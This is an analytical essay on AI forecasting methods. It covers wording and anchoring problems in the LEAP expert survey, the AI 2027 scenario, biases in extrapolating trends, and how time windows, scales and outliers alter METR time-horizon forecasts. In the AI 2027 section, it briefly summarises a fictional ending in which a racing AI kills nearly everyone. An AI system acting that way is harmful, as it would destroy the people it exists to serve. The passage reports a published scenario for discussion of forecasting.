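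Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow also asked specialists in international relations to look back at the Cuban missile crisis and judge, for successive days in October 1962, how likely it was to end more violently than it did. Some of them first divided the violent endings by number of casualties, area of fighting and weapons used. These specialists gave the violent endings a higher total probability than the others did, as support theory predicts. They all made their judgments in hindsight, knowing how the crisis ended, but the result again shows that detail can affect experts' probability estimates in their own field.

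### Three futures for 2030

The most disputed scenario question in AI forecasting comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has repeated since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, whom they compare with superforecasters and members of the public. The first survey described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030, in about two pages of text. Some of the contents were:

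| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that a mainstream publisher would release after normal editing | Novels fit for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with some guidance | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |

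Respondents had to divide 100% among three scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress. The average expert gave 28% to slow and 23% to rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

Yarrow Bouchard criticized the survey's lowest option, the "slow" scenario, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum a few days after the report came out in November 2025. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that this scenario describes something close to artificial general intelligence, and that using it as the floor could anchor respondents on fast progress. Bouchard would have preferred a lowest scenario in which AI stagnates or improves only modestly. In a later comment, Bouchard cited forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress. Their median date for a reliable general household robot was the middle of 2032,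 later than the slow scenario has robots doing simple chores.

A LEAP author, replying in a personal capacity, said that the question asks which scenario is "best matching", so a world with less progress than the slow scenario still counts as slow. The author also said that other LEAP questions allow for very low impact, and that no single question has to cover everything. The team had tried versions with a section on current capabilities, but a longer survey tires respondents and makes their answers worse. The author added that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

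"Best matching" fixes the logic, because every possible future now belongs to one of the three categories, but it does not address anchoring. Respondents may still take the three descriptions as the range that the organisers consider plausible, which would be an inference from wording of the kind Sher and McKenzie described. The word "slow" may also affect how respondents see the present. A commenter on Bouchard's post noted that it invites people to think of the slow scenario's capabilities as barely beyond what already exists. Murphy and colleagues' own summary says that progress in this scenario would "plateau at close-to-current levels", whereas Bouchard read the same four paragraphs as describing nearly human-level AI.

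Part of this disagreement comes from combining software and robots in one scenario. The software part corresponds roughly to a 50% time horizon of eight hours, and METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was already above that. Freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks, but less than a year after the survey, the software part of the slow scenario looks modest, while the robotics part does not. Respondents who expected fast progress in software and none in robotics had to decide for themselves how much weight to give each.

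Support theory also suggests that forecasts depend partly on how the organiser divides the possible outcomes into categories. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen reported in 2005 that people who divide probability among listed categories tend towards equal shares, which would be 33% each for three options. If an organiser split "slow" into "stagnation" and "modest improvement", the two together would probably get a higher total than LEAP got for "slow", even if nobody's view of AI had changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers governments a range for 2030 that runs from stagnation to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive tasks. No one seems to have asked the LEAP panel to put probabilities on a list like that.

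Benjamin Tereick, who disclosed that he had recommended a major grant to the Institute, argued that the answers are evidence against a large bias. Experts gave the slow scenario only 28%, so most apparently did not regard it as a high bar. He added that a strong effect should have made the answers inconsistent with those to LEAP's other questions, and he doubted that it had. Bouchard replied that nobody can say how the answers would have differed under another wording, and that if experts had given "slow" 95%, a defender could equally have said they had seen through the framing. Bouchard is right that answers to one version cannot show how its wording affected them. Tereick's comparison with other questions is a better test, but the questions measure such different things that it would detect only a very large distortion. The LEAP author said the panel is running experiments on framing and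 will publish them.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that questioning the same panel repeatedly may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. However, if the "slow" scenario raises everyone's expectations by the same amount in every round, repetition will not correct that error.

### What the 23% measures

A separate problem with the same question turned out to be easier to prove. The survey asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario when the Institute polls them in December 2030. The report gave the average answer as the chance of the scenario itself. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), the blogger titotal distinguished three questions that respondents and readers could easily confuse:

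- Will progress be rapid?
- Will the panel most commonly say that it was rapid?
- What share of the panel will say that it was rapid?

Consider someone who thinks rapid progress 23% likely. They expect the panel to say "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress has been rapid, and 20% if it has not. Their chance that the panel will say "rapid" is

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

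or about 36%. The panel can call progress rapid correctly or by mistake, and since this person thinks rapid progress unlikely, there are more opportunities for the mistake. The gap does not depend on a panel that leans towards "rapid". If the panel is wrong 10% of the time either way, the answer is 0.207 + 0.077, or about 28%.

The question about shares asks for the percentage of panellists who will say "rapid", not the probability that progress will be rapid. Suppose the same person, who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, expects 85% of panellists to say "rapid" if progress has been rapid and 20% if it has not. The probability-weighted average is 0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20, or about 35%. That is the best answer if the organiser scores forecasts by squared error, as titotal says LEAP does. Under absolute error, the best answer is the median, which is 20% because this person thinks progress will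 probably not be rapid. titotal gets similar figures from an example with 57 panellists and doubts that anyone works this out in the middle of a long survey.

We can also run the calculation backwards. Let a be the share of panellists that a respondent expects to say "rapid" if it is true, and b the share if it is false. A respondent who answers q has a belief p in rapid progress of

p = (q − b) / (a − b)

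If q = 23%, a = 85% and b = 20%, p is only about 5%. If b is 0 instead, p is 27%. For a respondent who misread the question and gave their own probability, p is 23%. The published average is consistent with all three values, so it is weak evidence of how likely experts think rapid progress is.

Some respondents probably misread the question. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, had described it wrongly in an online argument with Bouchard, and he took his own mistake as decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. Bouchard explained the difference using elections, where predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is not the same as giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

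The Institute asked in this way so that it could score the forecasts. Nobody can say objectively whether progress by 2030 will have been "rapid", but the Institute can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, the report's corresponding author, gave the example of a stubborn panellist, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens, and said it is still useful to ask Bob what his peers will say. titotal replied that nobody can separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel using only one number. An answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and is unsure about AI, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. He would ask directly for the probability of each scenario and add questions about the panel that can be scored.

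By early December 2025 the Institute had corrected the report and its announcement. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger told titotal that the report's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence and that the correction does not affect them much. titotal accepts this. The question was one of 18, and forecasts of electricity use or benchmark scores do not depend on it. But only a handful of the 18 were about AI progress in general, and people were most likely to quote this result.

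The correction leaves a problem related to the conjunction fallacy. The original announcement put a 23% chance on a scenario in which AI writes prizewinning novels, compresses years of research into days, outcompetes every software engineer and develops cures for cancer. Respondents were judging how many panellists would find this description a closer match than the other two, so the scenario might well be chosen even if AI matched the description in software engineering and research but wrote no great novels. A reader would naturally take the 23% as the chance that all four happen. The corrected sentence, quoted in a December blog post by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), still gives the same list of achievements after the 23%.

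*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used similar wording and much the same three scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026. Economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid, while superforecasters gave 45.0% to slow and 12.6% to rapid. The paper describes these numbers as each respondent's probability of ending up in a scenario, but elsewhere says that participants judged which scenario a panel of experts would pick. Both groups' figures for rapid progress are lower than LEAP's, but the respondents and dates also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of wording.

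The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a clearer question from the spring of 2026, which asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert gave 80%, but this answer combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. If a respondent thinks AGI is very likely, allowing for the panel's mistakes lowers their answer. For example, a respondent might think the panel would recognise AGI 90% of the time if it existed, and wrongly agree that it existed 20% of the time if it didn't. To answer 80%, that respondent must believe the probability of AGI is 86%.

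### AI 2027 and the year in its title

LEAP's scenarios list achievements without a plot. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025, tells a story almost month by month. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents that speed up its own research. Chinese spies steal one of its models. By March 2027 OpenBrain has a system that codes better than any person, and superintelligence follows around the end of the year. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone, and one in which the company slows down.

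The year in the title was earlier than its authors' medians. Alexander explained on his blog on the day of publication that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had been 2027 when the project began and had moved to 2028 by the time it ended. Other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year, and because changing the story would have been a nuisance. Alexander suggested reading it as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile for speed, that they could not safely rule out. (The authors have since revised their dates, as a later section describes.)

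The most likely year for an event can differ from the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2025, 12% to 2026, 18% to 2027, 16% to 2028 and the remaining 49% to later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that the event happens by the end of 2027 is only 35%, and the median falls in 2028. Most timeline forecasts have this shape, with an early peak and a long tail of later dates. A writer who sets a story in the most likely year will therefore usually set it before the median, and readers who mistake that year for the median will think the writer expects the event sooner than he or she does.

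The gap between Kokotajlo's median and the scenario's date is small, at one year, and the authors disclosed it. The gap is larger for his colleagues with medians in the 2030s, and more people see a title than read a blog post about medians. Surveying people about what to call the scenario was a sensible way to choose a title, but it didn't help readers judge how likely the date was.

### What scenarios are good for

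The best argument for scenarios is that they force a forecaster to be specific. "Transformative AI by 2030" could mean almost anything, but a forecaster writing a story has to specify which ability comes first, how it speeds up the next one and what governments do in the meantime. Critics can then object to a particular step. *AI 2027* presents separate forecasts of computing power, timelines, the speed of takeoff, AI goals and security, so that readers can reject one assumption and see what depends on it. About a hundred people from companies, nonprofits, academia and government commented on drafts.

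Readers can also check a dated scenario before its end date. If coding agents improve much more slowly than the early chapters describe, readers have reason to doubt the later ones. But this check is loose, because a long scenario contains dozens of claims, most without stated probabilities, and some will come true in almost any future. Readers can count the hits or the misses depending on whether they already favor the scenario. Getting the easy claims about 2025 right is also little evidence for the most important claim, that automated research will set off runaway AI progress in 2027.

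Scenarios are most useful when the organiser asks about each step separately, because a forecaster who doubts the first step can still give a useful answer about a later one. METR (2025) tried this in a pilot with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. It asked them to suppose that AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and then to give the probability that progress more than triples in speed. They separately judged what would follow from such a speed-up.

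Karger and colleagues used their scenarios in the same way, asking for forecasts of the economy both overall and under each scenario. Economists expected annual growth of 2.5% around 2050 overall and 3.5% if AI progress by 2030 was rapid. This let them separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about economics, which a single question about growth could not have done. They found that most of the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes was about how highly capable AI would affect the economy. The conditional forecasts also avoid much of the problem with the 23%, because respondents only had to suppose that the scenario was true.

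These uses don't require anyone to believe the story. The danger is that a reader will go from "I can see how this would happen" to "this will probably happen", as Tetlock's foxes seem to have done. A forecaster who has just read one detailed path to superintelligence in 2027 has not read equally detailed accounts of the many ways it could arrive in 2040, or fail to arrive. Support theory implies that the forecaster will give those other futures too little probability until someone describes them too.

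### No direct test on AI experts

No published randomized experiment appears to have tested whether reading a scenario such as *AI 2027* changes experts' forecasts of AI capability. The evidence for a possible effect comes from studies of the forecasters in Istanbul, of Tetlock's political experts, and of support theory in other fields.

The nearest study of AI experts has no control group. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard event at which Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean probability of extinction or a similar disaster rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and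 none raised them. This fits the idea that experts resist a story they already know, but ten people are far too few to show it. The event also included arguments and counterarguments, so people who changed their estimates may have been responding to reasons rather than to the story. The survey also asked about risk, not about when AI would reach particular capabilities.

Researchers have run randomized studies on the public. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey in which Americans read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or read no date. Those who read the near dates were not significantly more alarmed than those who read the distant one. The vignettes were short and had no plot, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a story as long as *AI 2027*. An experiment registered as *AI Beliefs and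 Policy Preferences* assigned participants to one of three video conditions in June 2026, but its main outcomes are expectations about work, income and policy. The registration includes no results.

A story may make the future it describes seem less likely. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) randomly assigned people to read letters from an imagined person living with the consequences of climate change. The letters contrasted a future in which society acts with one in which it does not. Readers felt more positive about the good future than the control group did, but thought it less likely to happen. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated. It suggests that an experiment on *AI 2027* should measure the probabilities readers give to both endings as well as the dates they forecast, because the story could make superintelligence seem closer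 but the safer ending seem less likely.

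## How charts, labels and time windows change the extrapolation of a trend

Many forecasters start from a chart of past results and extend the line by eye or with a formula. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people do this, mostly using invented sales figures, prices and case counts. They have found systematic errors, and the size of some depends on the axis, the label or the other charts a person has just seen. No published experiment appears to have shown AI experts the same benchmark series in different forms, so any conclusion about them has to be inferred from this research.

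### Forecasts flatter than the trend

People who extend a steep line usually draw it too flat, a tendency psychologists call trend damping. *Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) studied this in three online experiments. Participants saw a graph of 50 past values with some random scatter, then clicked on eight vertical lines to mark their forecasts for the next eight periods.

In one experiment, 299 British members of an online rewards scheme forecast straight-line trends, and the most accurate tenth earned a bonus. On average, their forecasts rose too slowly for the steepest line and too quickly for the shallowest, and both errors were larger when the points were more scattered. The steepest line rose by 6.2 pixels per period, but the forecasts rose by 5.42, or 4.89 with more scatter. The shallowest line rose by 0.6 pixels per period, but the forecasts rose by 0.89, or 1.20 with more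 scatter.

The older explanation of damping was that people start from the last value and don't adjust enough for the trend. That would make every forecast too flat, so it can't explain the forecasts for shallow lines. Harvey and Reimers think that people combine the trend in front of them with the trends they have learned to expect, and rely more on expectation when the data are noisy. Recent experience seems to shape these expectations. Participants continued a noisy line with a slope of 3.0 at 2.78 when they saw it among mostly shallower lines, and at 3.51 when they saw it among steeper ones. If the same holds for AI, someone who has just studied a steep benchmark curve may extend the next one more steeply.

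Damping is an error in these experiments because the experimenters built series whose trends continued. Real growth often slows as it runs into limits. Harvey and Reimers cite Gardner and McKenzie's analysis of 1,001 real series, in which a formula that gradually flattened the trend gave better long-range forecasts than one that continued it. A later comparison on 3,003 series confirmed this. An AI forecaster who draws a benchmark trend too flat may therefore be following a habit that works well elsewhere. Whether it works for AI depends on whether AI progress slows, which can't be determined from psychology experiments.

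### Exponential growth on two kinds of axis

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become. The classic experiment is by Wagenaar and Sagaria, from 1975. Two years later Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarised its results with a simple model:

forecast = last value × (α · e^(s·b))ⁿ

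Here b is the true growth exponent, n is the number of periods ahead, and s is the share of the exponent that the person takes into account. A perfect forecaster would have α = 1 and s = 1. The constant α was usually close to 1, but for most people s was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph.

The series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, for the years 1971 to 1975, grows by a factor of about 2.7 each year and would reach 22,026 in 1980 if it continued. With α = 1, the model predicts that a typical person will estimate about 400 for 1980 after seeing the numbers and about 180 after seeing the graph.

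*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) treats the 1975 experiment as flawed research that scientists cited more and more during the COVID-19 pandemic. But later researchers also found the bias with other people and other materials, and they found that its size depends heavily on presentation.

Timmers and Wagenaar reduced the underestimation of exponential growth by inverting the series. They showed 35 students quantities that shrank exponentially, much as one can report rising prices by how much petrol a dollar buys. Among students who had to predict the value in 1980, the median share s rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and about a quarter extrapolated correctly. Other students, who had to say when the series would reach a given level, did better still. The right answer was always 1980, and three quarters of them typically answered 1982 or earlier. One can likewise plot AI progress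 as the rising score that a fixed sum of money buys or as the falling price of a fixed score.

A logarithmic axis also helps people underestimate exponential growth less. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people each extended 20 graphs of an epidemic. They underestimated most on linear axes, especially when the outbreak was further along, and came close to the correct values on logarithmic axes. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* and likewise found less underestimation on a logarithmic axis and among people who knew more mathematics.

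The units of growth also matter. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) gave one group growth rates and another the equivalent doubling times, and the second group showed much less bias. METR's trend since 2019 could be described as growth of 262% a year or as a doubling about every six and a half months.

METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, and METR reports doubling times, so its regular readers are probably fairly well protected from the tendency to underestimate exponential growth. Someone who sees only a list of time horizons is less protected. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, the trend since 2024 gives a forecast of 93 hours a year later. A reader who took account of only a fifth of the trend's exponent would forecast about 9 hours.

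Trend damping may still affect readers of a logarithmic chart, where exponential growth appears as a straight line. If a reader flattened METR's steepest line by the same proportion as Harvey and Reimers's participants flattened theirs, the forecast would fall from 93 hours to about 65, or to 51 with the damping they found for more scattered data. The reader's line would look only slightly too low, because the logarithmic axis compresses the error. These figures may overstate the problem, since Ciccione and colleagues found that people extended straight lines precisely and with little bias.

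### Profits and losses

Harvey and Reimers's last experiment tested whether the name of a series changes how people forecast it. Each participant saw one graph. Some read that they were advising "a successful company" and had to forecast its profits, which would determine its acquisitions policy. Others read that they were advising "a loss-making company" and had to forecast its losses, which would determine whether to try to sell it. In each group, some participants saw a rising graph and others saw a falling one.

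After removing extreme answers, Harvey and Reimers analysed forecasts from 965 people. Forecasts of profits averaged 0.36 pixels above the trend, and forecasts of losses averaged 2.10 pixels below it. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = .003), and it increased for periods further into the future. But the effect was small, at less than 1% of the underlying curves' 300-pixel vertical range and less than half of the 6 pixels by which the straight-line series changed each period.

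This result is the closest laboratory analogue to narrative framing, which is presenting the same data with a story about what they mean. Suppose an organiser plots how well AI systems find weaknesses in software. The chart could fairly be titled "Progress in securing software" or "Progress in attacking software". If the result applies here, people would forecast slightly lower scores under the second title.

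Harvey and Reimers offer two explanations for the effect. People may be optimistic, expecting more of a good thing and less of a bad one. Or they may expect someone to act against a bad trend, as managers do when a company loses money. The researchers lean towards the first explanation because they had earlier found a similar effect in series without a trend. They suggest a test with good and bad quantities that nobody can control, such as volcanic eruptions. If labels still affected those forecasts, the expectation that someone would act could not explain it.

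If people expected managers to act, the result is not purely a framing effect as defined here. A fully informed person might also forecast losses and profits differently, because companies try harder to reverse losses. The instructions also differed in more than the label, and "successful" is information about a company. The experiment therefore shows that a description can change a forecast, but not that anyone made a mistake.

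Unlike the label "profits", a caption such as "progress is accelerating" implies what shape the curve will have next. That might make its effect much larger than 1%, or it might make readers suspicious of the caption, and the experiment doesn't show which.

### From sales charts to AI experts

Most participants in these studies were students or members of the public, and none had a reason to know the series they were extending. But AI experts often know which models the points represent, how the developers built them and what is wrong with the benchmark. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) reviews studies of people who forecast for their jobs, and these give some idea of how much such knowledge helps.

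One study compared practitioners who knew the product with practitioners who knew only the industry. Product knowledge made forecasts significantly more accurate, but industry knowledge alone did not. In AI, the equivalent of product knowledge would be familiarity with METR's tasks and how METR scores them, which many eminent AI researchers presumably lack. In another study, experienced warehouse planners forecast about as well as a statistical method on stable series and better than it on highly variable ones.

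Experience can also change how much people flatten a trend. Harvey and Reimers describe a 1983 study in which Keren gave people in Canada and Israel tables of food prices that rose exponentially. Both groups underestimated future prices, but the Israelis, who had lived through higher inflation, underestimated them by much less. Researchers who have watched AI benchmark scores climb for years may also flatten trends less.

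Professional knowledge does not remove every bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a research review, notes that exponential growth bias affects even people with an advanced education in mathematics. Feddersen describes managers at a British healthcare company whose adjustments made forecasts more accurate overall but too optimistic, a bias that resembles the effect of the profit label. Professionals can also make the opposite error to damping. Security analysts' adjustments made their earnings forecasts 54% more extreme on average at one year and 117% at two.

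Labels and axes probably have little effect on an expert who knows METR's series well and works from a doubling time instead of drawing a line. Labels moved forecasts by less than 1% even among people who knew nothing else about the data, and logarithmic axes and doubling times make exponential growth much easier to judge. But the expert still has to choose which doubling time to use.

### Three windows on METR's January table

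If the horizon is now h₀ and doubles every d days, then after t days it is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

Starting from the 320 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5, the three doubling times that METR published in January 2026 give:

| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | After two years | Time until the horizon is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 70 hours | 571 days |
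| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 255 hours | 380 days |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 1,612 hours | 258 days |

These figures illustrate the effect of the time window and are not forecasts. They assume that Opus 4.5 lies exactly on each trend and that growth continues unchanged. METR later corrected its estimates for recent models, lowering them by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's horizon were 20% shorter, the one-year figures would fall to about 15, 30 and 74 hours with the same doubling times.

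Across the windows, the longest forecast horizon is almost five times the shortest after one year and 23 times the shortest after two, but the slowest trend takes only 2.2 times as long as the fastest to reach 40 hours. That last ratio is the same for any target, because each doubling takes 2.2 times as long on the slowest trend. Two experts who use different windows will therefore seem much further apart if an organiser asks how long the horizon will be on a certain date than if they are asked when it will reach a certain length.

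METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, so even within that one window the forecast for one year ahead ranges from 57 hours down to 26. The choice of tasks also changes the result. On METR's older task suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would lower the one-year forecast from 93 hours to 54. When METR changed the suite, its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and both changes made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

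Every choice of time window affects the extrapolation, because a long window includes years when developers built models differently and a short one rests on few models. METR's new table has only 11 models that were state of the art, and the window since 2024 leaves out the earliest of them. A later section discusses whether the faster growth since 2024 reflects a real change.

Showing readers more history does not necessarily help them extrapolate, as Wagenaar and Timmers reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978). But the early points in an exact exponential series only repeat the growth rate that the later ones already show, while including the early years in METR's series changes the extrapolation.

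Experts who know the whole series may still start their extrapolation in 2024 because a chart does, without asking why someone chose that year. The chart cannot mislead them about what happened earlier, but the choice of starting year can change a one-year forecast far more than labels or damping did in the experiments.

### Half the time or four times in five

Anyone who quotes a time horizon has to choose a success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes has an 80% horizon of 80 minutes if β, the steepness of METR's fitted curve, is 1. If β is 0.6, so that success falls more gradually as tasks get longer, the 80% horizon is about 32 minutes. A writer could truthfully say that the model with β = 1 can do tasks of about five hours or tasks of 80 minutes, depending on how often it has to succeed.

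As long as β stays the same from model to model, the 50% and 80% horizons have the same doubling time and appear as parallel lines on a logarithmic chart. The 80% horizon then reaches any given length a fixed time after the 50% horizon. With β = 1, the delay is two doublings, which is about six months on METR's trend since 2024 and thirteen months on the trend since 2019. If newer models have a different β, the doubling times differ and the lines are no longer parallel.

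The right success rate depends on the use. A programmer who can check a result in a minute may accept a model that succeeds half the time, but a bank that lets a model move money without supervision needs a higher rate. The same curve with β = 1 gives a 99% horizon of only about three minutes, though that figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

The choice of success rate produces a framing effect only if people who see both charts answer the same question differently depending on which chart comes first. An organiser can avoid much of the confusion by stating the success rate in the question.

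### Does capability have a natural scale?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises in a nearly straight line, while METR's time horizons shoot upwards when plotted on a linear axis. A reader who saw only the ECI would think AI was improving steadily, and one who saw only the horizons would think it was improving explosively. Yet the two measures come from almost the same formula. METR's curve for the chance of success on a task of length t can be rewritten as

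p(t) = σ(β · [ln h − ln t])

This has the same form as Epoch's σ(α_b · [C_m − D_b]), with ln h in place of a model's capability and ln t in place of a benchmark's difficulty. Epoch plots capability itself, while METR plots h, the exponential of the equivalent quantity. If METR published ln h, its chart would look much more like Epoch's. The lines would not match exactly because the organisations use different tests, but most of the visual difference comes from plotting h instead of ln h.

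There is a strong argument that neither chart shows how fast AI is really improving, because general capability has no natural unit. Test results can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. We could stretch parts of the scale and squeeze others without changing the order of any two models, and we couldn't tell from the scores which version was correct.

The ECI has equal steps, but the S-shaped function σ defines them. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 73% to 88% each count as one unit of capability. A different S-shaped function could fit the scores about as well but space the models differently.

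Time horizons have this problem too. Hours have a true zero, and four hours is twice two hours, but an hour of human work is not a unit of capability. METR's estimate rose from 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to hours, that one step would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which few people would accept. On a logarithmic scale, the same increase is 1.2 doublings, compared with 6.5 between the original GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

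A model that can do eight-hour tasks could be worth far more than twice as much as one that can do four-hour tasks, if eight hours is enough to finish a whole job. It could also be worth hardly any more, if someone still has to check every step. Hours may therefore be a poor unit for economic value, even though employers pay for time.

The argument is convincing against claims about the size of a leap or about how far AI is from human level. It is weaker against forecasts, and one can test each forecast by asking whether it would still hold if the scale changed. "A model will have a 50% horizon of at least 40 hours by the end of 2027" passes this test, because any relabelling that keeps the order of the values moves the horizon and the 40-hour threshold together and leaves the probability unchanged. "An AI system will complete this particular task by this date" also passes, because it doesn't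 mention a scale. So does a group's median forecast, since the middle forecast stays in the middle.

The average of a set of forecasts depends on the scale used to calculate it. The average of 19, 37 and 93 hours is about 50 hours, but averaging their logarithms and converting the result back gives about 40. The scale can also change which forecast counts as more accurate. If the horizon after a year turns out to be 45 hours, the forecast of 19 hours is closer on a linear scale, with an error of 26 hours against 48 for the forecast of 93. On a logarithmic scale, the forecast of 93 is closer, because it is too high by a factor of 2.1 while the other is too low by a factor of 2.4. An organiser who scores forecasts by their distance from the outcome should therefore announce the scale in advance.

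Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the scale. If the doubling time is steady, ln h grows at a constant rate and h grows faster and faster. "Progress has sped up" is clear if it means that the doubling time has shortened or that the ECI is gaining more points per year. It has no definite meaning for capability in general until someone specifies a measure.

A chart's scale can also influence a forecaster's answer to a question that doesn't depend on scale. On a linear axis, a straight line from the original GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 rises by about two hours a year. Someone who extended that line would expect a horizon of about 7 hours one year after Opus 4.5, and would see almost no chance of a 40-hour horizon by the end of 2027. On a logarithmic axis, all three of METR's trends reach 40 hours before then.

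## What one outlying result can mean for a trend

A logarithmic chart can show that a new model lies far above the trend line, but not why. Its developer may have found something that will help every later model, or the test may have gone wrong. Forecasters who agree on every number in the chart can still make forecasts for the following year that differ by a factor of ten or more, depending on how they treat that one point.

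### Four readings of a high point

Suppose a trend has been steady for years, and the newest model's horizon is four times what the trend line predicts for its date. This residual of two doublings has at least four possible interpretations.

A result well above the trend line may be a measurement error, in which case the model's true horizon is near the line and the next models' horizons will be too. Or the jump may be real but isolated, because a company might spend unusually heavily on one model or train it on work that happens to resemble the test. That model can then do longer tasks, but later models follow the old trend.

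The jump may also be a level shift, which lasts but leaves the growth rate unchanged. For example, if other developers can copy a new training method, it may raise the horizon of every later model by the same factor. Finally, the jump may be the start of a slope change, in which growth itself becomes faster and later models land further and further above the old trend line.

Statisticians have standard formulas for most of these cases. Let y be the base-2 logarithm of the horizon, so that one unit is one doubling, and let the ordinary series be

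y(t) = a + b·t + e(t)

where b is the growth per period and e(t) is the usual scatter. An unusual event at time T, with a size of ω doublings, adds one of the following:

| Term | What it adds to the ordinary series |
|---|---|
| Additive outlier | ω at t = T only |
| Temporary change | ω · δ^(t − T) from t = T on, with δ between 0 and 1 |
| Level shift | ω from t = T on |
| Slope change | γ · (t − T) from t = T on, where γ is the extra growth per period |

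In a temporary change, the excess fades. With δ = 0.7, a common choice in statistical software, an excess of two doublings shrinks to 1.4 after one period and to about 0.5 after four. Released models don't get worse, so in AI a temporary change would be a lead over the trend that shrinks as later models land closer to the trend line.

An additive outlier can be either a measurement error or a real but isolated jump, which look the same in the series. But if the jump is real, a model with four times the expected horizon already exists.

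When the unusual point is the last one in the series, an additive outlier, a temporary change and a level shift of the same size all fit the data equally well. So does a slope change that began just before that point. These explanations differ only in what they predict for future AI models.

### Four forecasts from the same eleven points

In a hypothetical series, eleven models are released at quarterly intervals. The trend line starts at a horizon of 7.5 minutes and doubles every six months, reaching 4 hours by the eleventh model. The first ten models lie exactly on the line, but the eleventh has a measured horizon of 16 hours, two doublings above it.

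To forecast one year past the last model, a forecaster who discards the high point extends the old line by four quarters, or two doublings, and gets 16 hours. That is no more than the eleventh model has apparently achieved already. A forecaster who believes in a level shift adds two more doublings and gets 64 hours.

Someone else might simply refit the line to all eleven points by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared residuals. The average quarter is 5, and the squared distances of the eleven quarters from it add up to 110. Since only the last point is off the old line, the slope increases by

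2 × (10 − 5) / 110 = 0.091

and the line rises by 2/11 = 0.182 at quarter 5. Nine quarters later, at quarter 14, it is above the old line by

0.182 + 9 × 0.091 = 1.0 doubling

which gives 32 hours.

A forecaster who wants to capture the current pace might use only the last four models. Their average quarter is 8.5 and the squared distances add up to 5, so the slope increases by 2 × 1.5 / 5 = 0.6 and the line rises by 2/4 = 0.5 at its midpoint. At quarter 14 the difference is

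0.5 + 5.5 × 0.6 = 3.8 doublings

or a factor of about 14.

| Treatment of the last point | Doublings above the old line after one year | Multiple of the old forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard it | 0 | 1 | 16 hours |
| Refit all eleven points | 1 | 2 | 32 hours |
| Assume a level shift | 2 | 4 | 64 hours |
| Refit the last four points | 3.8 | about 14 | 223 hours |

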